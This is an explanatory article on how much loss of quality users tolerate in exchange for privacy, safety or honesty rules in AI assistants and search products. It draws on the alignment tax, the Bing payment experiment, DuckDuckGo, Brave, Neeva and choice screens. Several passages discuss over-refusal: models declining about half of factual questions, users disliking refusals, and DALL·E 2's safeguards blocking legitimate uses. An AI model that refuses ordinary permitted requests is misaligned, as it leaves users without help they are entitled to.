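# How much capability loss users will accept for a safer or more trustworthy AI

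## What it means to accept a less capable product, and how it is measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks on a computer. The company that runs it may promise that no employee reads the conversations, or train the underlying model to refuse requests that could help somebody make a weapon or to admit when it does not know something. Rules like these protect people, but they often make the product somewhat worse at what its users want. Users who dislike the trade-off can usually find a rival with looser rules. Makers of search engines and web browsers faced the same problem with personal data well before chatbots became popular.

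AI researchers call the developer's side of the problem the alignment tax, where "alignment" means making a model behave as its makers and users intend. According to *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), researchers use the term informally for a loss of capability, and measure it as the drop in scores on standard tests after alignment training. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates this performance tax from the money and time that alignment takes, and suggests expressing it in computing power. If a restricted model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unrestricted counterpart, the tax is 100%. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who build a model into their own software can easily switch suppliers.

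Users leave for a rival when a product becomes less useful to them, which a drop in test scores does not always show. The *quality penalty* is the usefulness a user loses because a company holds its product to a privacy, safety or honesty rule. *Tolerance* is the largest quality penalty at which the user still chooses the constrained product. The penalty can be zero or negative. Leike reports that when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, people preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original with 175 billion, although that comparison did not account for content restrictions.

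### Where the penalty comes from

Privacy rules make a product less useful by leaving it with less data for personalisation. In an extreme case, researchers split about half a million visitors to the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba into two groups and stopped using personal data to choose one group's home page recommendations. According to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), an account of the study by one researcher's business school, that group clicked on recommended products 75% less often and bought 81% less by value. The visitors had not chosen the change and could see no benefit from it, so the figures measure how much usefulness they lost, not how much loss they would accept. The loss is probably also close to the largest that privacy rules can cause, since shopping recommendations get nearly all their value from personal data. An assistant that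 explains a tax form loses far less usefulness without data about the user.

A safety rule makes a model less useful when it leads the model to refuse a request or give a weaker answer on a topic its maker considers risky. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safeguards, which interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rivals with fewer safeguards, became more widely used. Leike calls this only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. Refusing to help with a weapon mostly protects strangers, whereas a privacy promise protects the user who accepts the loss in capability.

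Under an honesty rule, a model should withhold flattery that users may enjoy and admit doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect of admitting doubt with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined 1%. The newer model got 22% of all questions right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. When it did answer, the newer model was right nearly half the time, against about a quarter for o4-mini. It got two percentage points fewer questions right overall, but users may well see a larger loss because it left about half the questions unanswered.

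Reducing errors by having a model decline questions loses more correct answers when the model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that answers a quarter of questions wrongly and declines whenever its confidence is too low. Bringing errors down to 5% meant losing 52% of its correct answers. On a scale of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simulated model scored 0.71. Most published results for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85 the loss is about 28%, and it drops below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. The paper proposes that the model instead give the doubtful answer and say how doubtful it is. That should reduce the loss, at least for users who can do something with a hedged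 answer.

### Notice, mind, act

A product loses a user over lower quality only if the user notices the drop, minds it more than they value the benefit of the rule that caused it, and then acts on it.

A slightly worse answer is hard to notice because users rarely see the better one beside it. Even users who do notice may stay. In a field experiment, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*) reversed the order of the ordinary results on Microsoft's Bing for some users. Those users rated Bing's quality lower, but the researchers detected no fall in the share who used it.

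Users can dislike an inaccurate answer but dislike a safeguard, such as a refusal, even more. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate true answers, false answers and refusals from an AI system. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

In Allcott and colleagues' model of demand, people change search engines only if they are paying attention and expect the gain in quality to outweigh the trouble of switching. Someone who has never tried the rival has to judge it by reputation. Inattention matters most where a product is the default, the one people get without choosing.

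If a company tightens a rule and no users leave, it cannot conclude that they accept the change. Some may not have noticed it, and others may already prefer a rival but not have switched yet. Both groups can leave quickly once a competitor advertises the difference, while users who accept the change would stay. Similarly, a safety guarantee can only attract users who have heard of it, and they must then prefer the product and switch to it.

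### Asking people and watching what they do

Researchers measure how much people mind a less capable product in two ways. They measure *stated preferences* by asking people to choose between hypothetical options. They infer *revealed preferences* from choices with real consequences, such as cancelling a subscription or turning down a payment.

A survey question tells people about the capability loss, and answering takes one click, so the answers show only whether people mind the loss. This makes stated preferences useful but poor predictors of whether people will leave. Real behaviour also depends on whether people notice the loss and act on it. It tends to overstate tolerance where people have failed to notice the loss or to switch products, and it understates the appeal of a safeguard that people do not know they have.

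The standard way to measure stated preferences is a *choice experiment*, also called conjoint analysis, a survey in which people choose between products whose features and prices vary at random. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six such choices. Each time, they could pick one of two invented subscription plans or neither. Because the features vary independently, the analyst can work out how much each one affects the choice. The method assumes that people weigh everything they are shown, but Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, notes that some respondents focus on one or two conspicuous features and ignore the rest.

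People also overstate how much they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and found that hypothetical valuations were 21% too high on average. Indirect methods, which include conjoint analysis, overstated willingness to pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions about price, according to *Quick but not dirty*, a notice from the University of Münster's Marketing Center. However, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites other pooled analyses that found choice experiments less biased than direct questions, and one that found stated values were 3.13 times the real ones.

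Haghani and colleagues reviewed nearly sixty direct tests of choice experiments. In many of them, people overstated how much they would spend in total, or how likely they were to buy at all, but the rates at which they traded one feature for another were reliable. Tolerance for capability loss is such a rate. Goods with a moral side are an exception. In one pair of experiments in the review, hypothetical answers overstated what people would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The researchers who ran them suggested that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. A safety rule that protects strangers is more like the wildlife campaign than the voucher, so surveys are likely to exaggerate tolerance for safety rules more than for privacy rules.

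*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay to get a feature, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to give it up or to put up with something worse. The two amounts can differ widely. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to give up that privacy, a ratio of sixteen where two is common. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) found marked differences of the same kind in a field experiment.

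Willingness to pay is likely to understate how much people care, since income limits it and many people resent paying for what they think is already theirs. Willingness to accept is likely to overstate it, especially in a survey, where people can name a high figure without consequence. Researchers also can't safely convert one into the other. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,000 American adults, with real money at stake, and concluded in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* that the link between a person's two valuations is weaker than most people assume. Choice experiments don't separate the two measures. In an earlier version of *What is privacy worth*, Acquisti and his co-authors discuss a conjoint study that valued website privacy at $30.49 to $44.62 among Americans, and object that the method cannot distinguish what people would pay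 for protection from what they would accept to do without it.

The distinction matters for AI products because a person choosing a first assistant gives up some quality to gain a safeguard, much as a buyer gives up money, while a person whose existing assistant becomes stricter loses something they already had. If the gap in the money figures carries over to quality, users will resist the same rule more when it is added in an update than when it is there from the start.

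### The logit model

To turn choices into a figure for tolerance, economists mostly use the *logit model*, a formula that converts the value of each option into the probability that a person chooses it. For a product j with a safeguard, a level of quality and a price:

value of option j = b_s × safeguard + b_q × quality − b_p × price + chance

The three b's are weights, which the analyst estimates from the choices people make. "Safeguard" is 1 if the product has it and 0 if it does not. "Chance" stands for everything the analyst cannot see, from a liking for the brand to a slip of the finger. Call the value without the chance term V_j. If the chance terms are independent and follow a certain standard distribution, then:

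probability of choosing j = exp(V_j) / sum of exp(V_k) over all the options k

If two products have the same price, but one has the safeguard and a quality penalty of d and the other has neither, their values differ by b_s − b_q × d. This difference is zero when d = b_s/b_q, so that ratio is the tolerance, the quality loss that exactly cancels the safeguard's appeal. Replacing quality with price gives b_s/b_p, the safeguard's value in dollars.

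In an invented example, a privacy guarantee is worth 0.4 units of utility, a percentage point of accuracy 0.1 and a dollar a month 0.04. The tolerance is then 0.4/0.1 = 4 points of accuracy, and the guarantee is worth 0.4/0.04 = $10 a month. Against an equally accurate and equally priced rival without the guarantee, the private product is chosen about 60% of the time, since exp(0.4)/(exp(0.4) + 1) is 0.599. If it is four points less accurate, choices split evenly. Beyond four points its share keeps falling gradually, because people differ and chance plays a part.

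The weights mean little by themselves because their size depends on how much noise there is in the choices. Dividing one weight by another removes the noise, so ratios are easier to compare across studies, but a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) showed this for the price weight and argued that the usual dollar values then have no definable margin of error, though other specialists dispute their account. The quality weight can cause the same problem. Allcott and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of search-result quality on people's choices from zero, and dividing by an effect that may be zero would give a tolerance for quality loss with no upper limit. Zou's experiment varied the plans' price and handling of conversations but not the quality of their answers, so it gives dollar values for privacy but no direct figure for the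 accuracy users would give up.

There is therefore less evidence on how much capability loss people tolerate than on what they say a safeguard is worth. The nine cases below cover privacy, safety and honesty, and range from surveys to experiments with real payments and data on real customers switching products. They test whether people tolerate a worse product as much as they say they will once they have to use it. They also test whether users who stay with a worse product didn't notice the loss, didn't mind it or didn't act on it.

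## Paying Google users to search with Bing

Switching search engines is free and takes about a minute, yet Google handles roughly 90% of searches worldwide. Google attributes this to quality, while its critics attribute it partly to the company's payments to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Google paid more than $26 billion for this in 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly.

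If quality explains Google's market share, its users should strongly dislike having to use another search engine. Allcott and colleagues tested this by paying Google users to search with Bing. The smallest payment a user would accept shows, in dollars, how much worse off they expected to be with Bing. The payments were real, and software on each participant's computer recorded whether they kept to the deal.

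### How the experiment worked

In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Chrome or Edge, Microsoft's browser, on a desktop or laptop. Of those who took the first survey, 2,354 installed a browser extension that logged which search engine they used and which results they clicked, from two weeks before the survey until two months after it. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who had searched at least ten times beforehand, stuck to one search engine, and kept the extension until the end. About 96% of them used Google.

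The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to a control group or one of three treatments. They asked the Active Choice group which search engine they would like as their default and showed them how to set it. This removed the effort of switching and made people think about the question, but gave them neither money nor experience with Bing.

People in the Switch Bonus group were offered $1, $10 or $25 to make Bing their default for fourteen days and do at least 90% of their searches there. They then chose their default again in a second survey, this time without payment. They knew about this survey from the start, so they had no reason to fear getting stuck with Bing.

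The Default Change group could earn $10 for using Bing for two days. After that, the researchers sent them no reminder and did not ask them to choose again.

### What it took to get people to switch

Simply asking people to choose had almost no effect. Bing's share of searches in the Active Choice group rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, which fits the small effect of the choice screens that European regulators have required. Nearly all Google users prefer Google, or at least believe they do. Money changed much more:

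| Payment for two weeks on Bing | Bing's share of searches |
|---|---|
| None (Active Choice group) | 1.9% |
| $1 | 31% |
| $10 | 64% |
| $25 | 74% |

Offering Google users $1 raised Bing's share of searches by about 30 percentage points. Raising the offer to $10 added another 33 points, and raising it to $25 added only 10 more. These figures include the searches of people who turned the offer down. Many Google users are therefore close to indifferent between the two, though about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. The $1 and $25 groups had only 74 and 90 people, and the $1 figure could be off by about 11 points either way.

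In the first survey, 61% of participants rated Google "a lot better" than Bing and another 23% rated it "a little better", which suggested a much stronger attachment to Google than their behavior did. Nearly a third of searches moved to Bing when people were paid a dollar. People can sincerely believe that one product is much better and still not care much which one they use.

To find the payment that would move exactly half of users, the researchers fitted a curve to these shares. The logit model assumes that tastes spread evenly on either side of the middle, which would not suit a market with a crowd of near-indifferent users and a long tail of devoted ones. They chose a lopsided distribution, the lognormal, instead. With their estimates for people who use Chrome, where Google is the default, the curve can be written as:

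share choosing Bing = Φ( ln(1 + 0.31 × (payment − 3.20)) / 2.90 )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The 0.31 reflects how much each dollar affects the decision, and the 2.90 reflects how skewed users' preferences are. At a payment of $3.20, the logarithm is zero and half of users choose Bing, so the median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks (95% confidence interval $1.85 to $4.49). At the sample average of eleven searches a day, that is about two cents a search.

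The formula predicts that 35% of users would switch for $1, 65% for $10 and 76% for $25, close to what happened. It also implies that getting 90% to switch would take about $130 each for two weeks. That estimate deserves little trust because nobody was offered more than $25, and the researchers capped preferences at $25 when they calculated users' gains and losses. But it does show that the payment needed rises steeply as more users switch. A company could win over the first half of its rival's users cheaply but find it almost impossible to win over the last tenth.

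People who searched more than the median participant needed $4.68 to search with Bing, compared with $2.35 for lighter searchers. The estimates are too rough to establish a difference, though it would make sense for heavy users to mind switching more. The median payment barely varied with income, at $3.11 for people earning under $40,000 and $3.16 for those earning more.

### What two weeks of use changed

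Of the people who switched to Bing for $10, 33% chose to keep it when the payments stopped. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the Switch Bonus group, including those who had refused the money, compared with 2.5% in the Active Choice group. Both groups had chosen freely with the same guidance, but the Switch Bonus group had also had the chance to use Bing for two weeks.

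Among people who accepted $10, the average rating of Bing rose from −1.43 to about −0.90 on a scale from −2 (Google a lot better) to 2 (Bing a lot better), which closed roughly a third of the gap. When the researchers later asked a sample of those who had stayed with Bing why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, and the experiment can't fully separate learning that a product is good from getting used to it. When the researchers reran their model assuming that habit explained everything, the predicted market shares hardly changed.

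People who received the $10 offer to use an unaltered Bing went from 12.7 searches a day to 16.2 during the paid period, then back to 12.0. The researchers suggest that these users may have needed more attempts to find the right result. Microsoft's reward points for searching with Bing could also have contributed to the increase.

In the model, two weeks of experience lowers the median payment only from $3.20 to $2.99, but it raises the share of Chrome users who would choose Bing without payment from about 3% to 18%, because so many are nearly indifferent. Similarly, if a company's users are close to indifferent between its product and a rival's, a new restriction that makes the product worth a few cents less to them every two weeks could drive away a sizeable share of its attentive users.

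Trying a product only makes people more likely to use it if they had underestimated it. Bing users already had an accurate idea of Google. After being paid to use it for two weeks, they made 16% of their searches there, compared with 18% among Bing users whom the researchers had only asked to choose a search engine. Each group had only about thirty people. Trials could therefore help a company win users for a safer product if people overestimate the loss in quality, but could put them off if they underestimate it.

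### Making Bing worse on purpose

Google and Bing differ in brand, layout and much else, so the payments don't isolate the effect of quality. To do that, the researchers reversed the order of search results for half of the people in the $10 Switch Bonus group, a treatment they called Ranking Degradation. The browser extension moved the best match to last place in a split second as each page loaded, and the researchers did not tell participants.

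People who saw the reversed results clicked, on average, a result that Bing had ranked about fifth, while people with normal pages clicked one ranked between first and second. The reversal also reduced clicks on ordinary results from about 34 to 27 per hundred searches and roughly doubled clicks on advertisements, from 1.7 to 3.6 per hundred.

People noticed the worse results. Their overall rating of Bing still rose by 0.16 points over the two weeks, compared with 0.54 among people with normal results, but their rating of the links' relevance fell slightly. Google users had evidently expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as the reversed pages made them.

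The experiment found no statistically clear evidence that the reversal made people leave Bing. Among those who had accepted the $10, it lowered Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of nine points to a rise of two. Since about a third of these people kept using Bing, a fall of 3.4 points would mean losing roughly one in ten of those remaining users, and a fall of nine points more than one in four. The experiment therefore rules out a mass departure, but not a loss large enough to matter to any company.

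A second treatment suggests how noisy these estimates are. For half of the $10 group, the extension removed most advertisements from Bing, which should have made it more pleasant to use. Bing's share fell slightly in this half too, again by an amount that could be chance. People with reversed results later used Bing less than people with normal results if they had seen advertisements as usual, but slightly more if their advertisements had been removed.

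In the model, the harm from the reversal is equivalent to losing two cents per two weeks, or 13 cents at the upper end of the confidence interval. The median user wanted far more, $3.20, to leave Google, which suggests that most of that amount pays for something other than the order of the links, such as familiarity, other features of the page or trust in the brand.

The two cents may not apply directly to other kinds of quality loss. A reversed page still contains every result, so a patient user can scroll to the bottom, but someone whose AI assistant refuses a request or answers it badly has no better answer to scroll to. The participants also got the worse version of Bing from the first day, so they never lost a better one.

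### Google's test on its own users

Google has run a similar test on a far larger scale. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in 2020 the company weakened several large parts of its ranking system for about three months to see the effect. Quality fell by one point on Google's internal measure, about twice the drop Google estimated would come from removing all of Wikipedia from its search results. Worldwide search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%. The court concluded that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing significant revenue.

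Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, objected to extending that result to bigger changes. He testified that the relationship might stop being linear, and that if Google made search much worse it "might actually lose a lot more traffic". The objection is reasonable, and the lopsided curve in the Bing experiment somewhat supports it. The number of users a given loss in quality drives away depends on how many are close to leaving, which changes as the loss grows. A small response to a small loss therefore does not show that a loss five times larger would drive away five times as many users.

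Revenue is also a doubtful measure of whether users stayed. Google earns money when people click on ads, and in the Bing experiment people clicked on twice as many ads when the ordinary results got worse. If Google's users reacted similarly, higher ad revenue could have hidden some loss of searches. Three months may also be too short for people to stop using a product they use every day, and experiments lasting many months are better at detecting this.

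Still, in both tests, people who searched with a noticeably worse product mostly kept using it. Google seems to expect this, since the court found that it doesn't consider whether users will go to particular rivals when it changes its search product.

### Staying without having chosen

The Default Change group shows how many people keep using Bing without deciding to. In this group, 81% accepted $10 to use Bing for two days. Those who went through with it could go back to Google on the third day. Among them, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

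When the researchers asked some of the people still using Bing why they had stayed with the new default, 38% said they preferred it. Another 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort.

The researchers estimate from this pattern that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning that they never reconsider their search engine and stay with whatever they have. A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. Right after the two paid days, about 77% of the group's Chrome users were on Bing. From the Switch Bonus group, the researchers knew that about 21% of Chrome users choose Bing freely after trying it. If everyone had reconsidered, Bing's share in the Default Change group would have fallen to about 21%. It levelled off at about 40%. Let x be the fraction who never reconsider, and therefore stay at 77%:

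77x + 21(1 − x) = 40, so x = 19/56, or about 34%

The confidence interval for the share of persistently inattentive users runs from 20% to 41%. It is partly an assumption that their inattention persists, as the experiment followed people for only two months. In the model, everyone else has an 82% chance of reconsidering their choice in any two-week period. The estimated effort of switching was worth less than a cent, because people who had help changing their default mostly kept Google anyway. Inattention may also be rarer among those who use a product most. The estimate was 17% for heavy searchers, though this is very uncertain, and 38% for light ones.

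Evidence from the Google trial fits this account. In 2015 Google secretly switched the search engine on 26 people's iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 of them did not notice. The participants showed "interest (but not huge urgency)" in switching back. In 2020 Google found that more than half of American iPhone users were unsure which search engine Apple's Safari browser was using. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80% of searches go to Bing.

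Some users do switch away from defaults. Google has about 80% of searches on Windows computers, even though these come with Edge and Bing. Most of those searches go through Chrome, which people have to install themselves, but Google already had that share when it launched Chrome. The court thought the likely reason was the quality of Google's search engine and its well-known brand. Antonio Rangel, an economist who testified for the government, said defaults have less effect when the product is poor or unfamiliar, or when users strongly prefer another brand. A default therefore probably protects a slightly worse product much better than a far worse one.

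Allcott and colleagues also simulated making Bing the default in every browser. Bing's share of American desktop searches rose from 11% to 50%, but it would be only 24% if all users were attentive and knew how good both products were. Roughly half of Bing's users in the simulation would thus be using it without preferring it, and the average user would be $73 a year worse off.

### How far the figures carry

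The participants were younger than American adults overall (average age 36, against 48) and more likely to have a college degree (58%, against 33%). When the researchers reweighted the sample to match American computer users by age, income and education, the median payment rose from $3.20 to $4.25, and the inattentive share barely changed, to 32%. They could not correct for the possibility that people who answer surveys for money change their habits for a dollar more readily than others would.

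The experiment covered only desktop and laptop computers, where changing the default is easier than on a phone. In 2016 Google estimated that if it were no longer the default in Safari, it would win back 70% of the lost searches on Macs but only 30% on iPhones. Inattention and the effort of switching probably matter more on phones, so phone users may put up with a worse product for longer.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Bing is comparable to Google in quality on desktop, though Google is far ahead on mobile devices. The payments therefore show how much people want to be paid to switch between two good products, one of which they wrongly believed to be much worse, but not how much they would want to switch to one that fails at tasks they care about.

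Three of the researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, used to work at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Gentzkow, has advised Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. Microsoft also supplied Bing data for a separate part of the study. At least one of the researchers had disclosed further relationships, according to an earlier version of the paper. These ties could bias the study toward either company, but the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting any data, which limits how much the ties could have shaped the main results.

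The experiment measures people's willingness to use a product they consider worse in exchange for cash, since Bing offered them no extra protection in return for lower quality. Google's users rated Google ahead of Bing on privacy as well, at least before they tried Bing. As a rough comparison, $3.20 every two weeks is about $7 a month, and a privacy or safety promise would have to be worth that much to the median Google user to make up for switching to a product in Bing's position. In Winegar and Sunstein's survey, the median American was hypothetically willing to pay $5 a month for data privacy.

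## Private search engines and browsers in the market

In the Bing experiment, Google users accepted money to use a product they thought was worse. The search engine DuckDuckGo offers privacy instead of money. It does not keep a profile of what a person searches for, and it relies on Bing for its results. Someone who switches from Google gives up Google's results and any tailoring to their history. DuckDuckGo's market share therefore gives a rough idea of how many people make that trade without being paid.

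### DuckDuckGo since the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's access to data held by Google and other technology companies. The leaks provide a good test of whether news of surveillance drives people to private search engines. The yearly averages below are from the web-traffic company StatCounter, as compiled in MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026).

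| Year | DuckDuckGo's share of US searches | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| 2013 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 2014 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 2018 | 0.70% | 0.29% |
| 2021 | 2.42% | 0.62% |
| 2023 | 1.93% | 0.54% |
| 2025 | 2.32% | 0.83% |
| 2026 (January to September) | 1.73% | 0.71% |

DuckDuckGo's share of American searches more than doubled between 2013 and 2014, but only from one search in 2,000 to about one in 800, and figures that small are unreliable. Over 70% of the rise to its 2021 peak came after 2018, years after the disclosures. By its own count, DuckDuckGo handled 35.3 billion searches in 2021 and 36 billion in 2024, according to Backlinko, so its growth had largely stopped. Fortune (2022) reported that Google handled trillions of searches in 2021.

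Google's search share in the United States fell by 3.2 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. DuckDuckGo's share also fell, by 0.2 points, while Bing's rose by 2.9.

StatCounter uses code on about 1.5 million websites to record which search engine sent each visitor, according to Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026*. The count misses searches answered on the results page and visitors whose browsers block the code. Blocking probably excludes more DuckDuckGo users than Google users, but it couldn't conceal a mass move to DuckDuckGo. If the count had missed half of DuckDuckGo's American users in 2025, and none of its rivals' users, DuckDuckGo's true share would have been about 4.5%. Grips Intelligence's *Search engine market share* gives a lower figure, reporting that DuckDuckGo sent American shopping sites 0.92% of their search traffic that year.

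### Brave and Firefox

Brave, a browser that blocks ads and trackers by default, has grown much faster. The company counted 101 million users in October 2025 and more than 130 million a year later, according to *Brave Search queries gain 56% in a year to 2.7bn a month* (Rijo, 2026). Brave's own search engine handles 2.7 billion queries a month, close to the 3 billion that DuckDuckGo averaged in 2024.

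Outsiders can't check these numbers, which do not quite fit together. The 2.7 billion searches in October average 87 million a day, but the same press release gives "more than 50 million" a day and a single-day high of 85.5 million, in August.

Brave's growth is also weak evidence that people will accept a worse product, because its users may be giving up very little or nothing. Brave advertises its browser as up to three times faster than competitors, and pages do load faster without ads.

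Mozilla has long marketed Firefox partly on privacy. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) put its share of desktop browsing at 5.64% in November 2026, up from 4.26% a year earlier. Yet TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) reported in June that the browser was losing millions of users a month. Both could be true if desktop browsing as a whole shrank, but the monthly shares are also erratic. *Fresh stats reveal Chrome bouncing back in desktop browser market share* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Edge and Apple's Safari reached highs in September and fell back in October. Desktop figures also leave out phones, which produce more than half of web traffic.

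### Neeva

Neeva initially asked users to pay as well as switch search engines. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's search and advertising products, founded it in 2019 with Vivek Raghunathan, another former Google employee. Its search engine showed no ads and did not track people. It launched in the United States in June 2021 at $4.95 a month, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*, and later added a free version. It attracted more than 600,000 users, most of them on the free plan, Mezha.Media reported. In 2023 Neeva closed its consumer search engine, and the data company Snowflake bought the company.

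Neeva's price was almost the same as the $5 a month that the median American in Winegar and Sunstein's survey said they would pay for data privacy. If half of American adults had been willing to spend that much on private search, Neeva could have had more than 100 million subscribers. But most of them had probably never heard of Neeva, so its failure does not prove the survey wrong.

In a closing post quoted in Thurrott's *Neeva Shut Downs its Search Engine*, the founders blamed the difficulty of getting noticed and wrote that it had been easier to persuade people to pay than to try a new search engine. They said that changing default settings was a nuisance and that many people did not know the difference between a search engine and a browser.

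Ramaswamy made a related argument as a witness in the antitrust case against Google. When the judge asked why Google paid billions for default placement if its product was already better than its rivals', Ramaswamy called the payments "an incredibly strong incentive for the ecosystem to not do anything", according to AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*. The judge found him particularly compelling. But Ramaswamy was also explaining the failure of his own company, Neeva, and most people who tried it never paid for it.

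### What choice screens did

If private products stay small because people never come across them, a screen that makes everyone choose should help them grow. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) measured what happened when regulators intervened in search. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to Firefox after the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology platforms, made browser choice screens compulsory.

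| Choice screen | Who saw it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search on Android, Russia, from 2017 | Owners of existing and new devices | Google's share down by over 10 points |
| Search on Android, European Economic Area, from March 2020 | People setting up new devices | Google's share down by less than 1 point |
| Browsers on iPhones, EU, from March 2024 | People who opened Safari | Firefox use up 113% |
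| Browsers on Android, EU, from March 2024 | Mainly people setting up new devices | Firefox use up 12% |

Both studies compare the change in the affected countries with the change elsewhere over the same period. In the 2023 working version by Decarolis and colleagues, Google's average share of phone searches in Russia fell from 67.1% in the eighteen months before the choice screen to 58.0% in the eighteen months after. Its share rose by 0.7 points in the comparison countries, so the raw effect is a fall of 9.8 points.

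Almost all of the share Google lost in Russia went to Yandex, a Russian search engine that already had 31% of phone searches and did not sell itself on privacy. Turkey's regulator did not use a choice screen but let phone makers pick another default. Google lost over 10 percentage points there too, again mostly to Yandex, which Huawei made the default on its phones.

In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), search engines at first had to bid for three places beside Google and pay Google each time a user chose them. After complaints from DuckDuckGo and others, entry became free in September 2021, and DuckDuckGo almost always appeared among the five engines at the top of the list. In their paper's appendix, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that DuckDuckGo gained 0.04 points under the auction and lost 0.06 under the free version, but either change could be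 due to chance.

The effect was weak partly because few people saw the screen. The working version estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points if every Android user had seen it.

Apple's browser choice screen reached far more people. Firefox use on iPhones was about 12% above its expected level in the first month, 64% in the eleventh and 98% in the thirteenth. The later rise followed an update in which Apple removed the "Not Now" button and began replacing Safari with the chosen browser at the bottom of the home screen. On Android, Chrome usually stayed at the bottom of the home screen whatever the user chose.

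Akesson and colleagues also roughly estimated the effect on Android users who saw the screen. In a survey of five European countries, 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If only they saw the screen, a 12% overall rise means a rise of about 33% among them (12/0.36). Samsung accounts for about half of Android use, and some of its phones did not show the screen. Excluding all Samsung phones raises the estimate to 68%.

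These are large percentages of a small number. Firefox averaged roughly 870,000 daily users on iPhones from 2022 to 2025 across the EU, which has about 450 million people. Daring Fireball's *Firefox Users on iOS Have Doubled in France and Germany* (2025) made this objection to an earlier Mozilla announcement, and added that some people had surely picked Firefox by mistake.

The browser makers' figures are more flattering. Brave said its daily iPhone installations in the EU rose by 50% when the choice screen appeared. According to Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, people have chosen Firefox on a choice screen more than six million times. Selecting a browser doesn't necessarily mean using it, however. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use on all phones was 26% higher in the long run, which is about a million extra daily users. That would be one for every six selections, though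 some of the other people who selected Firefox may use it occasionally or would have installed it anyway.

Mozilla describes the researchers as independent, but it supplied the data and employs two of the seven. One of them, Gemma Petrie, co-wrote the Mozilla post, according to OSnews.

### Why so few people switch

Perhaps most people do not value privacy enough to give up anything for it. The muted reaction to Snowden's disclosures supports this, because they were widely reported and DuckDuckGo was free. So does DuckDuckGo's failure to gain from the European choice screen, where users could choose it with one tap.

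People may instead doubt the quality of smaller products. Google users underrated Bing until they had used it, and they probably underrate DuckDuckGo too, since it relies on Bing. Seeing a product's name on a choice screen does not correct this. Choice screens mostly helped brands that people already knew, and in Decarolis and colleagues' model, users compare Google only with the rival most familiar to them.

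Neeva's founders would say that people never encounter the alternatives, and the iPhone results support this, since Firefox gained most where the most people saw the choice screen. Established companies also have many ways to keep their products visible. *DuckDuckGo pointe les dark pattern de Google sur Samsung One UI* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo complained in October 2026 that a Google search bar had appeared on Samsung phones after an update, even for people who used another engine. Users could remove the bar.

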